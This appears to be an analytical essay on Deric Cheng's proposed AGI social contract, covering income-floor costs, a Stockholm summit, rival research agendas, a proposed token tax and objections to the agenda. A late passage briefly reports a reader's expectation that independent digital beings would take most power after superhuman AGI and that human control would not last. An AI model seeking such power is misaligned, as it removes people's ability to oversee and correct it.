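He put the cost of the NIT at about $650 billion, a sixth of the cost of the basic income. A person with no income would get $12,000, and the payment would fall steadily to zero at an income of $50,000. About a third of households earn less than that. If their incomes are evenly spread, the average payment is half the maximum, so the cost is $12,000 × 330 million × 0.33 × 0.5.

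Most of this saving comes from comparing a gross cost with a net one. The NIT takes away 24 cents of benefit for each dollar a single person earns. A basic income paired with a 24% tax on the first $50,000 of earnings has exactly the same effect:

| Earnings | NIT payment | Basic income minus the tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 − $0 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $7,200 | $12,000 − $4,800 | $27,200 |
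| $50,000 | $0 | $12,000 − $12,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $12,000 − $12,000 | $100,000 |

The $3.96 trillion is the total of all payments before subtracting the tax that takes most of it back, while the $650 billion is the net amount. Cheng grants that the two schemes are nearly identical economically and can leave everyone with the same income, which undercuts his main argument about cost. His political argument still holds, because a smaller headline figure and a targeted payment may be easier to pass. But a basic income has a practical advantage, because it normally arrives every month, in advance, whereas an NIT usually depends on last year's tax return and so doesn't help someone who has just lost their job.

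The $650 billion estimate is also shaky because Cheng multiplied a payment per *person* by the share of *households* below the threshold. A family of four with no income would get $48,000 and lose all of it by the time the household earned $50,000, so they would lose 96 cents in benefits for each extra dollar they earned. Few people would take a job on those terms. Phasing the payment out more slowly would extend it to households with higher incomes and cost more.

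Cheng thought that America could get 90% of the way to an income floor with "relatively minor tweaks" to the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the pay of low earners. In 2023 it was worth at most $600 to someone without children, compared with $7,430 for a family with three or more. He would raise the maximum for people without children and extend the payments to people without jobs. The second change isn't minor, since Cheng himself calls the work requirement the main ideological difference between the EITC and an NIT. Some of the best evidence for the credit also depends on that requirement, such as studies that attribute to the EITC up to a third of the growth in single mothers' employment in the 1990s. An unconditional payment might not have that effect, though encouraging people to work would matter less if AI had taken most of the jobs.

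Mass unemployment would make the NIT much more expensive. If 60% of people had no income, it would pay them about $2.4 trillion a year (0.6 × 330 million × $12,000), plus whatever it paid to low earners among the rest. If nobody earned anything, it would cost as much as the basic income. The 60% scenario is more extreme than 60% unemployment, since most children and many adults without jobs live with someone who earns. Still, the NIT is cheap only while most people have work, when it is needed least.

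Wage taxes couldn't pay for the NIT in that situation. Cheng's post put federal revenue at $4.4 trillion. If two thirds of that comes from taxes on labour and those receipts fall by 60%, revenue drops to about $2.6 trillion, and the NIT would use up nearly all of it. The payments come to about 8% of current US output, and would be a smaller share if AI made the economy grow. The country could still afford them, but the money would have to come from profits and capital. Cheng partly anticipated this in 2024, when he wrote that people who want to share the wealth from automation should support better enforcement of corporate taxes worldwide, and perhaps a progressive tax on the largest multinationals. Even if the money were found, $12,000 is below the official poverty line for a single person and a poor substitute for a salary.

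### The summit in Sweden

In August 2025 Cheng brought 18 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the OECD and elsewhere to a venue near Stockholm for a week-long, invitation-only summit on the AGI social contract. Perrigo (2025) covered it for TIME in *The AI Summit Where Everyone Agreed on Bad News*. The public could attend one evening, for which Emerge Lakefront's *AGI Social Contract Panel Discussion* (2025) advertised speakers from OpenAI, the OECD, the Future of Life Institute and the European Commission, and topics including windfall taxes and AI dividends.

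The summit produced four draft statements. The first was that AI will probably widen inequality within countries and leave many working and middle-class families worse off. The second was that it will widen the gap between countries with AI infrastructure and those without. The third was that rich individuals and corporations may come to dominate politics unless governments intervene. The fourth was that most people could lose power, well-being and a sense of purpose as their labour loses value.

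Cheng had described the statements to TIME as a "consensus". After the article came out, he said that some attendees disagreed with some of them, and that all had taken part in a personal capacity. TIME published a correction on 30 August. Google DeepMind declined to comment and OpenAI didn't respond. The statements therefore can't count as the position of any AI company, or of all 18 attendees.

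Cheng also passed on some of the attendees' proposals, including a new international institution, similar to the IMF, to ensure that wealth from AI reaches the whole world and not just the one or two countries where the AI companies are. The IMF is a slightly odd model because it mainly lends money that countries have to repay. The US also holds enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions. If an AI fund had the same rules, the US would have a veto over it too, despite having the most to lose from sharing the wealth.

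Governments could also run pilots of basic income and shorter working weeks now. In the April essay, Cheng argues that voters will probably have to feel an economic shock before they accept large reforms. A government that had already tested its policies could then act quickly. The Windfall Trust has since written that no clear playbook exists for such a shock. A pilot can measure what people do with an extra $1,000 a month while jobs are available and the money comes from outside. But it provides little evidence about the hardest case, a country where jobs are scarce and a shrinking tax base has to fund the programme.

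Cheng has also become more interested in timing. In June 2026, *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal 2026) argued that AI's effects will come in several waves and that each calls for different policies. On that view, adjustment assistance and an NIT needn't compete. Governments could retrain displaced workers while there are still other jobs for them to move into, then provide a permanent income floor once there aren't.

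Deric Cheng's long-term aim is to separate economic security from employment entirely, as he explained in January 2026 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)*, which also covered new tax and welfare systems and coordination between countries. A system that provided security without employment could replace lost wages, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power that came with them. After the Swedish summit, Perrigo described the worry that people in rich democracies owe their living standards less to their legal rights than to their ability to withhold their labour. People who live on a government payment have nothing comparable to withhold if a later government cuts it.

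## How does it compare with other agendas, and do the objections succeed?

Cheng's project was one of several attempts in 2025 to plan for an economy with very capable AI. That September, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set economists nine "Grand Challenges" in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, ranging from growth and innovation to how people would find meaning without work. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) listed the 21 questions that make up the challenges in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*. About six of the questions address the same topics as Cheng's agenda: three on inequality, jobs and safety nets, two on the concentration of power, and one on crises such as sudden mass unemployment.

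According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is 1% a year, output from the same inputs would double every 14 to 23 years instead of every 70. An economy could meet this standard with nearly everyone employed. It could also fall short while AI displaced millions of people, if the machines were only slightly cheaper than the workers. Displacement without much growth hurts public finances most, so this definition excludes a world in which Cheng's policies would be badly needed.

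The think tank RAND assumes much less about AI. RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025) introduces a volume of research on how fast different sectors should adopt AI, and how to weigh speed against privacy, safety and workers' well-being. It says AI could raise productivity and ease the federal debt, but admits that RAND can't predict much about the labour market. It raises the social contract as one question among many.

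Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, makes the strongest assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from AI that can replace human researchers. On the trends it cites, the research effort of AI systems would grow about 25-fold a year, against about 4% for humans, and a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. If a tax treaty then took five years to negotiate, technology would advance by half a century's worth in that time. The paper's opening list of challenges includes AI takeover, new weapons and the rights of digital beings, but not unemployment.

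| Agenda | AI it assumes | Main questions | Readers | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* | Exceeds people at virtually all cognitive work | Who gets income and security when labour loses value? | Policymakers, researchers, the public | Five example topics, no finished proposals |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Multiplies productivity growth | How will AI change growth, income, power and well-being? | Mainly economists | Questions for research |
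| RAND | Spreads through the economy, with no set threshold | How should society trade speed against other goals? | Policy, industry and community leaders | Better measurement and risk management |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Replaces human researchers | What must people settle before change becomes too fast? | People who expect superintelligence | Six kinds of preparation, such as spreading data centres across democracies |

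Cheng's agenda is the only one of the four that centres on household incomes, and it is the most explicit in calling for policies a government could adopt. The economists are more cautious, partly because the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which publishes their work, doesn't allow policy recommendations in its papers. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, therefore offers frameworks for thinking about policy instead. Cheng can recommend policies, but he has no formal model behind most of his claims. He also relies on AI researchers' predictions that AGI is close, whereas Forethought at least argues for its assumption from measured trends.

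### Was the field empty?

In March 2025, Convergence told donors that the economy after AGI had no concrete policy proposals and no organisations working on it. It overlooked the Windfall Clause and the Windfall Trust, among others.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land. The money and shares would go to every adult American. With companies worth about $50 trillion and land worth about $30 trillion at the time, the tax would have raised $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman expected the annual payment to reach about $13,500 after a decade of growth. Paying the tax in shares would leave existing shareholders with about 78% of their original stake after ten years.

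This proposal is at least as concrete as anything on Cheng's list, and it addresses a problem that a cash payment doesn't, since citizens would own part of the companies that replaced them. But they could sell their shares, and many people without wages would have to.

Academic work was also further along than Convergence implied. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) had identified eight challenges for policymakers, starting with inequality. A month before Convergence's appeal, Stiefenhofer (2025) called for a renegotiated social contract with a basic income, public or cooperative ownership of AGI, and progressive taxes on AGI capital.

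A weaker version of the claim is fair, since most of these works name a type of policy but leave out the rate, who would collect the tax and what happens when companies cheat. That July, the computer scientist David Duvenaud helped convene a workshop on what a stable civilisation after AGI might look like. He said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path.

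The gap has narrowed since. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, an NBER paper, examines how different combinations of faster growth, job displacement and a rising capital share would affect US federal debt. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares how several redistribution proposals would affect inequality in three worlds: one where AI is only a tool, one where it fully automates some essential tasks, and one where it automates all of them. The difference between the last two matters a great deal, because as long as one essential task still needs people, their labor limits production and their pay can rise with output. Workers lose that protection once machines can do every essential task.

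### What a more detailed proposal looks like

A token tax shows how much detail a policy needs before anyone can check it. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on those charges. At their example rate of 10%, a company that sold $1 worth of tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

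The token tax is a kind of "robot tax". Such taxes try to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. An older idea is a levy on firms that automate and lay people off, but it requires proof that automation caused the layoffs. Cheng's adjustment assistance would have the same problem. A token tax needs only a record of sales. The government of the customer's country would collect it, so Argentina could tax AI that its residents use even if the model ran in Virginia. This is an advantage over corporate tax for countries without their own AI companies.

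Collection would fall to the cloud company that runs the model, in three steps:

1. It checks the AI company's token count against its own logs.
2. If it can't verify the count, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the model's inner workings.

Cheating would be fairly easy at first. The same sentence can break into tokens in several valid ways, so a company could report the lowest count. It could also bill for an expensive model and secretly run a cheap one, or misreport the hidden tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps are unsolved technical problems, so only the intrusive third step is available for now. A firm that runs an open model on its own chips wouldn't go through a cloud company at all. For that case, they suggest research into monitoring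 the hardware, including an international register of advanced chips.

The bigger problem is that the tax would miss businesses that replace workers with AI. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt sales to businesses. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay nothing, although a student who used a chatbot for homework would pay. The exemption is standard economics for a consumption tax, but it removes much of the reason for having a robot tax.

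Irwin and colleagues' proposed token tax is also vulnerable to falling prices, because it is a percentage of the price and shrinks as tokens get cheaper. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a more efficient model might produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, and the tax on tokens would stay the same. But that holds only for a fixed charge per token. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. If prices fell that fast, people would have to use ten times as many tokens each year to keep revenue steady.

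If federal taxes on labour fell by a fifth, the government would lose about $570 billion a year, based on Cheng's revenue figure. A 10% token tax would replace this only if taxable sales reached $5.7 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of current US output. So the tax could supplement other taxes but probably not replace taxes on wages.

Political opposition might stop a token tax before any of this matters. The US threatened European countries with tariffs when they taxed digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure over token taxes, though they think a coalition such as the EU could resist it. They have also become more modest about the idea. In the March 2026 version, *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), they presented the tax as an effective way to reduce the economic risks of AGI, but in the later conference paper they mainly call for research on it.

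### Would powerful AI make the agenda irrelevant?

The most serious objection to Cheng's April essay came from a reader who thought it didn't take powerful AI seriously. In the reader's view, only about half of the research questions matter if superintelligence is coming. A world with superintelligence under human control would be so rich that ending poverty would take perhaps 0.0001% of its resources, and somebody would surely pay for it.

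This objection is partly right. The essay's figures on replaceable jobs come from studies of much weaker technology. Cheng's October 2025 scenario gives everyone access to a superintelligence but leaves the economy fairly familiar, and it is hard to see why a superintelligence would change so little.

The claim about poverty is weaker. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them the full $3 would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1% of world output, and that overstates the cost because they already have some income. The world can afford this now and hasn't done it. For the same sum to be 0.0001% of output, the economy would have to be about 7,500 times its present size, which would take 34 years even at 30% annual growth.

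Still, the objection doesn't depend on such an extreme figure. In an economy ten times as large, the cost would already be below 0.1%. As it falls, more individuals and governments could pay it alone, so one generous trillionaire might be enough. This makes absolute poverty less likely in the long run, provided that at least one of those who control the wealth is willing to share it and nobody stops them.

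But the same people would then decide how much everyone else got, and could change their minds. Irwin and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil and so have little reason to look after their citizens. They go too far in suggesting that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. Saudi Arabia is a better example of a government that pays its citizens well but gives them little say. Norway has oil wealth too, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. If that order matters, we should settle who controls AI wealth before it arrives, which is a better argument for Cheng's agenda than the risk of poverty.

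Another reader doubted that humans would stay in control long enough to need a new economic policy. They expected independent digital beings to hold most of the power less than five years after superhuman AGI. After that, people would flourish or perish depending on whether those beings cared about them.

If this is right, much of the agenda loses its value, because a tax works only while someone can make the taxpayer pay. But the agenda could still be worth working on. Someone who puts the chance of lasting human control at 30% should discount the value of the long-term policies by 70%. Whether the remaining value justifies the effort depends on how many people already work on the agenda and what else that person could do. Short-term policies could also matter even if human control doesn't last, since five years without wages would be long enough for a family to lose its home.

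If people keep control for only a short time, some decisions become more urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people reach them before technological change speeds up. Economic displacement may be one way people lose control, since governments that no longer depend on workers have less reason to listen to them. The objection is much weaker against Cheng's questions about ownership and political power than against his questions about retraining.

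### Is the bargain new, or even real?

A third reader thought AI was not a special case. In this reader's view, new technology has always brought political change, so societies have been revising the social contract all along and don't need to start now.

That is a fair criticism of Cheng's language, but his argument requires only a reason why the usual process of revision might fail, not a sudden break with the past. Workers' loss of bargaining power is one such reason. Even when employers needed workers, the process could be very slow. Engels' Pause lasted from roughly 1790 to 1830.

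Cheng accepted the complaint that his history leaves out slavery and indentured labour, but he didn't draw out its consequence for a new social contract. Employers and landowners needed enslaved people's work, yet enslaved people got neither income nor security in return, so being needed was clearly not enough without legal and political rights. This suggests that a new social contract should put at least as much effort into protecting those rights as into replacing wages, whereas the five topics in the April essay are mostly about money and liability.

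### Are economists the right people to ask?

Some people who work on AI risk think the economics of transformative AI is overrated as a field. They argue that economists have a poor record on advanced AI and tend to assume the future will look normal. They prefer interdisciplinary projects and think it is too late to build an academic field from scratch.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives this view some support, because even in the survey's rapid scenario the median economist expected most American adults to remain in the labour force in 2050.

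Academic publishing is also slow for a field where the technology changes every few months. The agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which is a list of questions, took nearly two years to go from slides in December 2024, to a working paper in September 2025, to the eleventh issue of *Communications of the ACM* in 2026.

The objection applies less to Cheng, who has brought in forecasters, lawyers, philosophers and staff from AI companies as well as economists. Economics is also still needed to work out who really pays a tax and how much it raises. An economist would probably have caught Cheng's mistakes about the cost of a basic income. Economists have also become harder to dismiss as complacent. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined more than 200 signatories of a statement calling for urgent preparation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). One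 of them was Daron Acemoglu, long known for modest estimates of AI's effect on growth.

### Who has taken notice?

The April essay, *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, drew little interest on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it scored 13 points. Established users' votes count for more there, so the score may reflect only a handful of readers. Cheng's forum profile showed 330 points in total. The forum is a likely place to find an early audience for this subject, though scores there are a poor measure of influence on governments.

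In its own impact review, Convergence Analysis claimed a much wider reach for its work in 2024, with coverage in mainstream media, use in universities and more than 184,000 viewers on social platforms. Those claims cover the whole organisation, not just the economic work. Its examples of policy influence are unrelated to economics. It said that its advice informed a proposed US rule on reporting by AI developers, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included some of its recommendations.

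Convergence Analysis claimed that Threshold 2030, part of its economic work, had led to new collaborations and research priorities. The Windfall Trust's later scenario workshops make this fairly credible.

The best independent evidence is TIME's article on the summit in Sweden, which shows that Cheng got people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the OECD to spend a week on the subject. His appearance on the Future of Life Institute's podcast is weaker evidence, because the institute had paid for Threshold 2030.

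Economists were already building the field of transformative AI economics before Cheng's first essay on it, so its growth is hard to credit to him. That growth includes a summer course for graduate students at Stanford and a course taught by the training organisation BlueDot. Three of the four organisers of the 2026 statement wrote the rival academic agenda. Korinek is listed as a contributor to Cheng's anthology, so ideas may have travelled between the two projects, though more likely from the economists to Cheng.
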